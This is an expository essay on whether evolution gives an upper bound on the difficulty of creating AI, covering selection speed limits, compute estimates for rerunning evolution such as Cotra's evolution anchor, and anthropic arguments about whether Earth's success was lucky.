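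In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates and defends a limit, first published in 1995, on how fast selection can add information to a species. He measures the information in an animal's traits. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. When a pair has n offspring and the population stays constant, two of the n survive to replace their parents. This selection can supply at most log₂(n/2) bits. The limit is one bit for four offspring and about 12 bits for a fish that lays 10,000 eggs, so 2,500 times as many trials raise the limit about 12-fold.

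The limit covers everything selection improves, including immune systems and limbs. For illustration, Worden assigns a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain. Over an estimated 100 million generations, that sets a rough upper limit of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, on the design of any animal brain. The human brain expanded quickly for about two million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years. Even a full bit per generation would have added only 10 kilobytes of new design. Worden concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. If that is right, nearly all the search behind human intelligence went into building a primate brain.

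### What sex adds

Worden's limit reached readers interested in AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which estimated the selection pressure on mammals at roughly one bit per generation. Yudkowsky later added a note that computer simulations had not supported the mathematics. The physicist David MacKay had already published a model, in 1999 and in a 2003 textbook, in which sexual populations gain far more than one bit per generation.

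In MacKay's model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Random genomes have G/2 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. For G = 10^8, that is a gain of about 4,000 good positions in one generation.

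Without sex, the survivors' offspring are copies of their parents, so most of the variation is gone and only new mutations can replace it. Progress drops to about one bit per generation. With sex, each child takes a random half of its genome from each parent, which restores most of the variation and lets the next round of selection gain about as much again. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports the same contrast: the gain per generation grows as the square root of the number of genes in sexual populations, but is one unit in asexual ones. Sex makes this difference because each death removes an organism with an excess of bad variants at thousands of positions. One death can therefore count towards thousands of replacements, whereas Haldane's calculation counts the deaths needed for each replacement separately.

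Worden objects that MacKay never defines the information gained, and that counting good positions does not measure it. The objection is fair for the first generation. About one random genome in five would be 0.8 standard deviations above average by luck, so by Kimura's definition the 4,000 good positions gained are worth only about two bits. But the gains accumulate, and the population reaches nearly all 10^8 good positions within a few tens of thousands of generations. Such a genome is worth nearly 10^8 bits by any definition, so the average gain is still thousands of bits per generation.

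Worden also objects that the benefits of different genes do not simply add up, as MacKay's model assumes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme works, so the enzymes' contributions multiply. Multiplication alone barely changes MacKay's result, because survival in his model depends only on how organisms rank, and multiplying equal benefits gives the same ranking as adding them. Changes that are useless or harmful until others are in place are a bigger problem for the result. Worden thinks eyes and brains depend on such changes throughout, since one wrong connection can disable the organ. However, brains vary from person to person in countless small ways and still work, so at least some of their design must allow gradual improvement. The main disagreement is over how much of it does, which neither model settles.

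### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved that the information gained per generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures how much fitness varies within the population. This limit holds for any relation between genes and fitness, and is up to N times as high as the limits of Kimura and Worden.

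The earlier limits assumed selection strong enough to force an outcome. Such selection is inefficient because much of its effect goes into spreading a gene quickly, and only the final result counts as information. In the extreme case, it gains one bit per unit of C. Very weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of C. It only shifts the odds at each position, but small shifts at many thousands of positions can together change an animal a great deal.

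Hledík and colleagues give an example in which a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03 set the limit at 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Over the 80,000 generations in which the human brain expanded, this limit would allow 48 million bits, compared with 80,000 at one bit per generation. They think evolution is unlikely to have been that fast, because some selection was strong and some of it reversed earlier gains.

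| Result | What it assumes | Most that selection can gain per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | At most 10% of deaths are selective | 1/300 of a gene replacement |
| Kimura | Haldane's rate, with cost converted into bits | 0.29 bits |
| Worden | n offspring per pair, of which two survive | log₂(n/2) bits, or 1 bit for n = 4 |
| MacKay, without sex | Fitness is the number of good positions | About 1 bit |
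| MacKay, with sex | The same, with reshuffled genomes | Of the order of √G bits |
| Hledík and colleagues | Any relation between genes and fitness | kNC bits, or 600 in their example |

The limits also differ on how much parallel trials add. Worden's formula does not include population size, N, so under it a billion animals can gain no more information in a generation than a thousand can. The general limit grows in proportion to N. Asexual populations fall in between. Their rate of adaptation grows with the logarithm of N, according to *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009), so going from 10^9 organisms to 10^18 only doubles it. The value of 10^18 trials therefore depends on which case applies, and for our ancestors that probably changed with the gene and the period.

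### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome sets a firmer bound. Each letter can hold two bits, so 3 × 10^9 letters hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, regardless of how many organisms have lived and died. Hledík and colleagues note that less than 15% of the human genome shows detectable selection, which lowers the bound for that part to 9 × 10^8 bits. The actual content is probably smaller, because many different sequences would do the same job. But the rest of the genome could also hold a considerable amount of information, spread across so many letters that selection on any one of them is too weak to detect.

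Mutation erodes this information, and selection has to restore it. Watkins calculated how much information a population can maintain if each letter mutates with probability u per generation. For an asexual population, the limit is on the order of 1/u times the logarithm of the population's size. If u is 10^-8, 1/u is 10^8, which is close to Kimura's total. With sexual reproduction, the limit rises to the order of 1/u², or 10^16, far more than the genome can store. That result requires a population of at least 25 million and assumes that each child inherits from the whole population at once. Smaller populations can maintain less, but Hledík and colleagues find that the size of the genome is usually still the tighter limit.

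Baum's estimate of 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, for the program in human DNA is well below these limits. A human brain has roughly 10^14 connections between neurons, so the genome cannot list each one and must instead contain rules for growing them and for learning. Baum argued that this compactness explains why minds can cope with situations their ancestors never met. A short program has no room to store the answers to a vast number of tests, so if it passes them, it has almost certainly captured some regularity in the world.

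Suppose a program of n bits passes m independent tests without error. By a standard theorem of machine learning, it is then very unlikely to fail more than a fraction ε of new tests of the same kind, provided that m is somewhat larger than n × ln 2/ε. For 80 million bits and a failure rate of 1%, m is about 5.5 billion. Even Moravec's 10^18 trials are far more than that.

The analogy is loose, because lives are not independent tests and no animal passes all of them. Much of what an adult knows also comes from experience, not from the genome. And a compact program may still be hard to find. Baum thought that finding one takes enormous computation, most of which evolution had already done. His argument therefore implies that the program engineers need is small and gives them a reason to copy from biology, but it doesn't offer a fast way to find that program.

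### Learning which variations to try

All these limits measure how much information selection adds to the genome. They don't account for how that information affects later trials. Suppose an animal would run faster with longer legs, and separate genes set the lengths of its left and right legs. A useful change then needs two particular mutations at once, which even a billion animals will almost never produce. If one gene sets both lengths, a single mutation is enough. Biologists call this capacity to produce useful variation evolvability.

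Richard Watson, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and several colleagues have argued that lineages become better at evolving in much the way that neural networks learn. In a 2014 model, he and his coauthors simulated organisms whose traits develop through a network of interacting genes, and alternated between selecting for one pattern of traits and another. Mutations tended to survive if they strengthened links between genes that were active together, and a simple learning rule for neural networks strengthens connections in the same way. Afterwards the gene network could produce a whole pattern when given only a fragment of it. In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2017), Kouvaris, Watson and colleagues evolved networks on patterns built from shared parts. Some networks then produced new combinations of those parts that selection had never favoured. This worked better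 when links between genes reduced fitness, just as penalising connections helps keep a neural network from memorising its examples.

Selection can do this without foresight because it favours the links for their immediate effects. The benefit lasts only while new challenges resemble old ones, and the researchers chose patterns that met this condition. If the same thing happened in animals, a mutation in an early mammal was more likely to help than one in an early worm, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution had shaped what mutations could do. That would support Baum's case for counting the earlier trials as well.

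### Redundant trials

Natural selection has gained 10^8 bits since the Cambrian, on a generous estimate, or one bit for every five billion of the 5 × 10^17 animals in the reconstruction of Moravec's figure. A single perfectly chosen yes-or-no test yields one bit. By that standard, almost all of evolution's trials were redundant, because so many repeated earlier trials or ended in accidents.

Some of the repetition was useful, however. A gene that improves survival by 1% makes no visible difference to one animal, and it takes tens of thousands of lives to distinguish its effect from luck. Engineers can avoid running so many trials if they can repeat a test under identical conditions, but not when results are noisy.

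A small answer can still require a long search. Suppose a lock has 30 switches, so its combination is 30 bits long. If the lock opens only when every switch is right, finding the combination takes about 500 million attempts on average. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, 30 attempts are enough, even though the combination is the same length. An engineer who wants to skip evolution's redundant trials needs a test that, like the clicks, detects partial progress, in this case towards intelligence. Knowing the number of bits in the genome doesn't help in finding one.

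## What it would cost to compute evolution's trials

In his last reply to Moravec, Hanson pointed out that his model left out the resources each trial requires. If engineers reran evolution's search on computers, each trial would require enough arithmetic to simulate an animal and judge how well it did. Premise 4 then becomes a question about computing power. Published estimates for the whole search range from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP, mostly because people disagree about what the computer would have to simulate.

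### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals. They reasoned that a fitness function for intelligence would probably have to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks, and that this is usually the most expensive part of an evolutionary algorithm. Their estimate multiplies three quantities:

1. **Neurons alive at one time.** They gave each of 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24. This is deliberately generous, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Another factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest brings the total to 10^25. Humans before agriculture contributed fewer than 10^18.
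2. **Computation per neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more again, or up to about 10^10. At the other extreme, models that treat groups of neurons as units could cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron.
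3. **Speed.** Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run means going 10^9 times faster than life.

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, since 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44. But their inputs for the lower figure give 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34, a thousand times more than the 10^31 they printed.

They concluded that a century of hardware growth would not be enough, and the error makes that conclusion look weaker than it is. Ordinary computers were then taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, going from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s to 10^31 FLOP/s would take almost exactly a century, reaching 10^34 would take 120 years, and reaching 10^44 would take nearly 190.

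Newer animal censuses lower the estimated number of neurons. Fewer than 10^18 insects would have about 10^23 neurons in total, and the world's soil nematodes, with about 300 each, have roughly the same number. Multiplying by the same factor of ten to account for all other animals gives about 2 × 10^24. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron, which spans ten orders of magnitude.

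The one-year deadline also creates a speed problem that extra machines can't solve, because each neuron's updates have to happen in order. Suppose the model updates each neuron once per simulated millisecond. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, it has to finish each update within a picosecond, but a 4 GHz processor takes 250 picoseconds to complete one clock cycle. Even at one update per cycle, the simulation would take 250 years.

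### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities. The largest of these, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her derivation.

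Animals diverged from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the animals alive at any moment, she took 10^21 nematodes performing 10^4 FLOP/s each. The total is then

10^16 seconds × (10^21 × 10^4) FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Using roundworms to represent the whole animal kingdom does not affect the result very much. Cotra noted that seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people, or none. Insects would not change the total much either. Her figure for a nematode is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, and at that rate the 10^23 neurons of today's insects perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

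Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's are the speeds a computer would need to finish in one year. Multiplying a speed by the number of seconds in a year gives the total:

| Estimate | Speed needed to finish in a year | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 10^31 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^38 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 10^34 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
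| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 10^44 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Cotra | 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s | 10^41 FLOP |

Cotra's total is a third of the recalculated low end. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each need the same computing speed as 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each. The agreement also depends on assuming that simulating a neuron takes very little compute. If intelligence depends on details that only a compartment model captures, the compute required is ten billion times higher.

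Even 10^41 FLOP is far beyond anyone's means. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022), an explanation of Cotra's report for general readers, gives the 2020 price of computation as about one dollar for 10^17 FLOP. At that price, the evolution anchor would have cost 10^24 dollars, or about ten billion years of world economic output. AI chips of the early 2020s performed roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so the run would have used as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 25,000 years.

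### The world around the brains

Sempere objected that the anchor counts only the computation needed to simulate neurons. A neuron's activity depends on the signals it receives, and those come from an environment that the computer must also simulate. A program that learns to play Go, for example, needs a board as well as a neural network. Sempere did not know how detailed an environment intelligence requires. For scale, he noted that the video game Minecraft needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and that a supercomputer built for weather and climate runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and simulates only the atmosphere.

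Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated the computation needed to simulate an environment for evolution. Running the hardware for Minecraft for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For a global simulation of the atmosphere on an older supercomputer, they got 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That figure is too high because it assumes the machine runs for the full period, when it could simulate a day of weather in 25 minutes. Using the computation per simulated day, the total is again about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Any of these figures would add at most a few trillionths to the evolution anchor.

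However, a single game of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. One reader, replying to Sempere, estimated how much computation a world for all of them might need. Giving the environment 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little under half of what the brains use, would provide nearly 10^12 FLOP/s for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, about as much as a good graphics card. That might be enough for animals the size of a dog, but each worm's share is only 4,000 FLOP/s. Simulating every worm's surroundings at 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP.

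The reader thought the worms hardly mattered and would have used the computing budget for larger animals. That is reasonable, but it implies that the worms' brains, which make up the whole anchor, hardly matter either. A total that counts the worms' neurons but leaves the worms out of the environment describes neither a full rerun of evolution nor one that uses less computation.

Other replies suggested that simple games played for an enormously long time might be enough, because much of the complexity in an animal's world comes from other animals, whose brains the estimate already counts. One commenter objected that cells and immune systems also solve hard problems without neurons, so the anchor leaves out some of life's computation.

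Shulman and Bostrom expected an artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature. Researchers were already developing AI programs in abstract settings, such as mathematical theorem proving and simple game tournaments, and a designer could choose a setting that rewards abstract reasoning over fast reflexes. Another way to avoid simulating the world is to give each candidate a robot body and test it in the real world. The trials would then run in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom thought important steps might take millions of years.

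### Simulating every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose, gives a much larger estimate. The blogger accepts that neurons are the right thing to count when one brain learns during its life, because their activity changes the brain. But evolution changes DNA, and a neuron affects which DNA survives only through the animal's fitness, which also depends on the heart, the gut and the weather. The blogger therefore argues that a true upper bound has to include all of these, and proposes simulating them molecule by molecule.

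It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment. At 1 FLOP per second for each atom, over 10^16 seconds, the total is

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP.

The essay gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a slip. They also think its estimate of the computation needed per atom is far too low, and standard practice in molecular simulation supports them. These simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so each atom would need about 10^15 updates per simulated second, which raises the total to at least 10^75 FLOP.

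Nobody has a reason to run the simulation these figures describe. The argument about DNA shows that bodies and surroundings influenced which genes survived, but that does not mean a computer must track their atoms. A program can determine whether a predator catches its prey without simulating the chemistry of the predator's teeth. The essay itself says there is little reason to think AI development will ever run into this bound.

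### Limits from energy

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, approached the question from the supply of energy. Whatever computation evolution did, it ran on the energy available on Earth. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, proportional to the temperature. Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
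2. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The budget therefore allows about 10^47 erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two orders of magnitude.
4. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
5. Real physical systems fall short of Landauer's limit by four or five orders.
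6. Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, which removes another two or three.

Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The stated reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the result could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46. Only the first two steps in the estimate are close to established physics.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human brain, on the assumption that the average joule reaching the Earth produced less computation than a joule used by a human brain. Their upper bound was 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or 2 × 10^40 when they used the energy consumption of the whole human body. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are lower still, between 10^37 and 10^38.

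"Upper bound" is too strong a term for these estimates. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over a million times more than Ahuja and Schmidt's figure. The difference presumably reflects energy that never reached a nervous system.

Part of that reduction is easy to justify. The 200 billion tons of carbon that organisms take up each year store roughly 8 × 10^21 joules, about one five-hundredth of the energy budget. If brains as efficient as ours had used all of it, the total would be 4 × 10^44 FLOP. Reducing that to 6 × 10^40 requires nervous systems to have received only about one part in 7,000 of the energy life captured. That fraction may well be right, but it is an estimate of how much animals think, not a physical limit.

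Engineers also can't use energy limits to determine how much a rerun would require. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. To simulate a falling stone, for example, a computer has to calculate a path that the stone follows without any calculation.

### What the search would search through

A rerun of evolution also needs a set of possible brains to choose from. In nature, DNA and the chemistry of development determine which brains a mutation can produce. A programmer has to write rules that do the same job. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (Lin, 2022) argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search.

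According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger space than the algorithms of 2020 offered. A brain sends signals backwards as well as forwards through a complicated network. The rules for updating its state seem more complicated than those of artificial neural networks, and its structure changes during life. Lin also noted that a rerun of evolution would need simulated bodies to connect each brain to its environment. Given the state of virtual reality, she did not expect simulating the environment to hold up progress, though it might account for a significant share of the cost.

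Lin did not estimate the size of the missing search, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If one mutation in ten produces a workable new brain in nature, but only one in a million does under the programmer's rules, the search needs 100,000 times as many trials. If the rules exclude every workable design, no amount of computation is enough. The programmer therefore has to find a good encoding, the same problem that determined whether early life belonged in the count of trials.

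One critic, replying to Lin, attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions about whether the brain has some special architecture that such a search would miss even with 10^44 FLOP. By the critic's account, Lin thought this about 50% likely and Cotra nearer 10%, while the critic thought even 5% was too high given AI's progress. Lin accepted this description and replied that this uncertainty may matter more to forecasts than anything in the biological calculation. Someone who shares Lin's intuition has little reason to care whether the anchor is 10^41 or 10^45 FLOP.

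| What the estimate covers | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of all animals | 10^41 FLOP | Cotra |
| The same, plus one Minecraft world or one atmosphere | Still 10^41 FLOP | Ahuja and Schmidt, following Sempere |
| The same, plus detailed surroundings for every worm | 10^48 FLOP | A reply to Sempere |
| Every atom of living things and their environment | 10^60 FLOP | *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, with its arithmetic corrected |
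| The Earth's energy, with Landauer's limit adjusted | 10^45 FLOP | Erdil, as reported by Ahuja and Schmidt |
| The Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10^40 FLOP | Ahuja and Schmidt |
| The Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | Ahuja and Schmidt |
| A search over possible brain designs | Higher, by an unknown amount | Lin |

### What an engineer could save

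Engineers who wanted intelligence would not copy evolution faithfully, because much of its search was not directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. In deadly surroundings, animals tend to die before learning pays off, which weakens selection for intelligence. A lineage can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would notice and accept worse designs for a while. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that it doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. Watson's work on evolvability suggests that lineages do exploit such patterns to some extent, so engineers may save less search by exploiting them than this list implies.

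Simulating a smaller population could greatly reduce the computation. Cotra observed that animals are as numerous as their food supply allows, and that nothing adjusted their numbers to make the search efficient. The reconstruction of Moravec's figure has 5 × 10^17 animals in our line, each living for a year. If their brains averaged ten million neurons, about as many as a small fish has, and each neuron took 33 FLOP/s, one life would take 10^16 FLOP and the whole history 5 × 10^33. That is more than seven orders of magnitude below the anchor. Even if every animal had a human brain, the total would be only 1.6 × 10^40 FLOP.

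Shorter tests would also reduce the computation needed. Shulman and Bostrom think a fitness function could plausibly evaluate a design in far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. Replacing a year of life with an hour of testing would divide the computation by about 9,000, from 5 × 10^33 to 6 × 10^29 FLOP. At the 2020 price, that would cost six trillion dollars.

Skipping lethal mutations saves much less computation than one might expect, because an embryo that dies before it has a brain performs no neural computation, and estimates based on neurons already exclude it.

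Engineers cannot simply multiply these reductions together, however. Simulating a population of a billion takes less computation than simulating all the world's worms, but only if the engineer already knows which lineage to follow. An hour's test may miss what an animal would learn in a year, and a noisier test needs more trials to detect the same improvement. Cotra expected artificial environments to give less noisy results than nature does, which would reduce the number of extra trials but would not help if the test measured the wrong ability.

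Shulman and Bostrom therefore declined to estimate the total saving. They wrote that "for aught we know" it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to their own range, these three numbers lead to completely different conclusions about a one-year run:

| Saving | Speed needed, from the recalculated low end | Speed needed, from the high end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^34 FLOP/s | 10^44 FLOP/s |
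| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^29 FLOP/s | 10^39 FLOP/s |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^24 FLOP/s | 10^34 FLOP/s |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^9 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |

An ordinary phone runs faster than 10^9 FLOP/s, while 10^39 FLOP/s is 10^23 times the speed of the K computer. Choosing between the rows would require a case in which evolution and a designed search both produced the same general ability, and the computation each used was recorded. Shulman and Bostrom had no such case. They thought the argument from evolutionary algorithms might depend on cutting the computation by as much as thirty orders of magnitude.

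### Upper bound or best guess

Cotra used the anchor mainly as a soft upper bound. She gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast and thought it about 90% likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020. She also believed that engineers could improve on evolution fairly easily, but she did not lower the figure. One reason was that she might have undercounted elsewhere, for example by ignoring the computation needed to simulate the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons. So 10^41 is a count of neural activity, and she left the possible savings and omissions to offset each other.

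Alexander was content with that, because he thought the total irrelevant "except as an extreme upper bound". He suggested that human intelligence surely did not require the evolution of Australia's marsupials, for example. Sempere relied on the number more heavily. He found the anchor a forceful argument because he was convinced that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a good chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. If rerunning evolution could take many orders of magnitude more computation than estimated, that argument is much weaker.

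Ahuja and Schmidt trace much of this dispute to an ambiguity between how much computation evolution did and how much people would need to evolve intelligence on modern computers. The anchor estimates part of the first quantity. It is an upper bound on the second only if an environment that takes little computation to simulate is good enough, programmers can write a suitable encoding, and Earth's success did not take unusual luck. Erdil would raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude to account for such luck. If all three conditions hold, the anchor is probably far too high to be a best guess, because it includes the computation for 10^21 worms that an engineer could leave out.

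Ahuja and Schmidt also doubt that FLOP are a sensible unit for what evolution achieved. By one estimate they cite, training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the anchor's nematodes would perform in two seconds. If computation alone measured progress towards intelligence, GPT-4 would be about as capable as anything nematodes could evolve into in that time.

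## Whether success on Earth shows that the search was easy

The trials, bits and FLOP counted so far are all from Earth, where the search succeeded. Premise 2 holds that it succeeded without extraordinary luck. Moravec assumed this in 1978 when he reasoned that designing the equal of anything that evolved cannot be impossibly difficult. But if only one living planet in a million ever produces intelligence, a search as large as Earth's usually fails, and each success takes, on average, a million times as many trials as evolution made here.

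### Why one success is weak evidence

The physicist Brandon Carter used a mousetrap to explain the problem in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Someone who wants to know whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for a rat, it would have caught a mouse under either theory, so the catch doesn't favor either one. People who look to their own planet for evidence that intelligence evolves easily are in the same position because of the observation selection effect.

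Ege Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* applies this to the evolution anchor. The anchor of 10^41 FLOP is the computation of one planet's search, so a true upper bound would be that figure divided by the probability that such a search succeeds. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, with one success per 10^1000 planets with life, the bound would be 10^1041 FLOP. Erdil worried that the estimate could be worthless because nobody knows the probability.

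### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Whether the existence of human beings is evidence about that probability depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom compare two answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each person should reason as if picked at random from a reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that people should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

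The two assumptions give different results in a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Each person knows these rules but cannot see the other rooms. One of them then learns that her room is among the first ten.

With SSA alone, she starts by considering heads and tails equally likely, because everyone who exists is in her position either way. She then learns that her room is one of the first ten. On heads, everybody is in those rooms, but on tails only 1% of people are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

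With SIA, she first considers tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends up with even odds.

Two hypotheses about evolution can take the place of the coin's two outcomes. On the first, nearly every planet with life produces intelligence, and on the second, only one in 10^1000 does. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers on either hypothesis find that they evolved, so learning this doesn't change the odds between the two. Under SIA, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of about 10^1000, because it implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. Even if all the biological evidence favoured the second by a trillion trillion to one, the first would still be favoured by about 10^976 to one.

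However, SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it does not favour the easiest possible evolution. Our planet took 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no aliens in our galaxy. If intelligence always evolved quickly, fewer civilisations would arise this late, and earlier ones might have colonised the Earth before we appeared. Shulman and Bostrom add that advanced civilisations might run vast numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. Such civilisations could claim most of the available resources even if intelligence were some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Making intelligence more common than that would add few observers, so SIA would not favour it further. SIA would still give negligible probability to the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely rare.

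The usual objection to SIA is that it yields confident claims about the world from almost no evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain that it exists. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a "presumptuous philosopher" who, without any experiment, chooses one theory of physics over another because it implies more observers. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin 2020) applies the same reasoning to the idea that life spreads between stars. It argues that a universe where this happens would have a billion times as many civilisations, so we probably live in one. Some readers will accept that conclusion, and others will reject SIA because of it.

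One problem with SSA is that its results depend on the reference class, which it does not specify. If the class contains only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number makes no difference and the odds stay even. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births like a room number and implies that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. Several philosophers proposed SIA to avoid that conclusion.

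Someone who accepts SIA can therefore accept premise 2 with little further argument. Everyone else needs evidence that would have looked different if intelligence were hard to evolve.

### Intelligence in other lineages

Abilities that our ancestors did not need can provide evidence of how easily abilities evolve. Suppose that echolocation exists either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. People could have evolved on a planet without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth favors the second hypothesis by a factor of 100. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of an ability in separate lineages, is evidence for the same reason. Our existence guarantees that each ability we needed evolved once, but not that it also evolved in other lineages. Carter judged eyes easy to evolve and wings harder, since only a few lineages have wings. He knew of no organism with freely turning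 wheels.

Signs of intelligence appear in animals only distantly related to us. Shulman and Bostrom give dates for the last ancestors we share with three groups:

- **Octopuses:** at least 560 million years ago. The ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do.
- **Crows and ravens:** about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.
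- **Elephants:** about 100 million years ago. Their use of tools and sense of number may be comparable to those of great apes.

Moravec had already relied on such cases in the 1970s. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair and returns several times, then grips the bowl with three arms and pulls the cork out with another. He also told of elephants that stuffed their bells with mud before stealing bananas at night. These are anecdotes, but later experiments on octopuses, crows and elephants support the general point.

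Fossils add further cases. Mussini's *Children of time* (2023) compares brain sizes using the encephalisation quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. An early relative of elephants that lived about 35 million years ago scored about 0.2, a tenth of what elephants score today. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos scored about 0.5, while dolphins now score 4 to 5. Monkeys in the Americas also evolved large brains independently of Old World monkeys and apes. Mussini concludes from this pattern that the step from simple animals to minds like ours is probably not what limits the number of technological civilisations.

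These cases make it unlikely that learning, memory and tool use were each a fluke, but the cases may be less independent than they look. Nearly all the growth in Mussini's mammals happened within the last 50 million years, so a global environmental change could have triggered it everywhere at once. Several successes would then reflect one piece of luck. Mussini considers this but prefers the explanation that life has been diversifying faster and faster and has therefore produced more kinds of mind.

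The animals also inherited some of the same traits. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, inherited from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses may likewise have had some obscure feature that later brains depended on. If that feature arose through extraordinary luck, all of those brains depended on the same lucky event.

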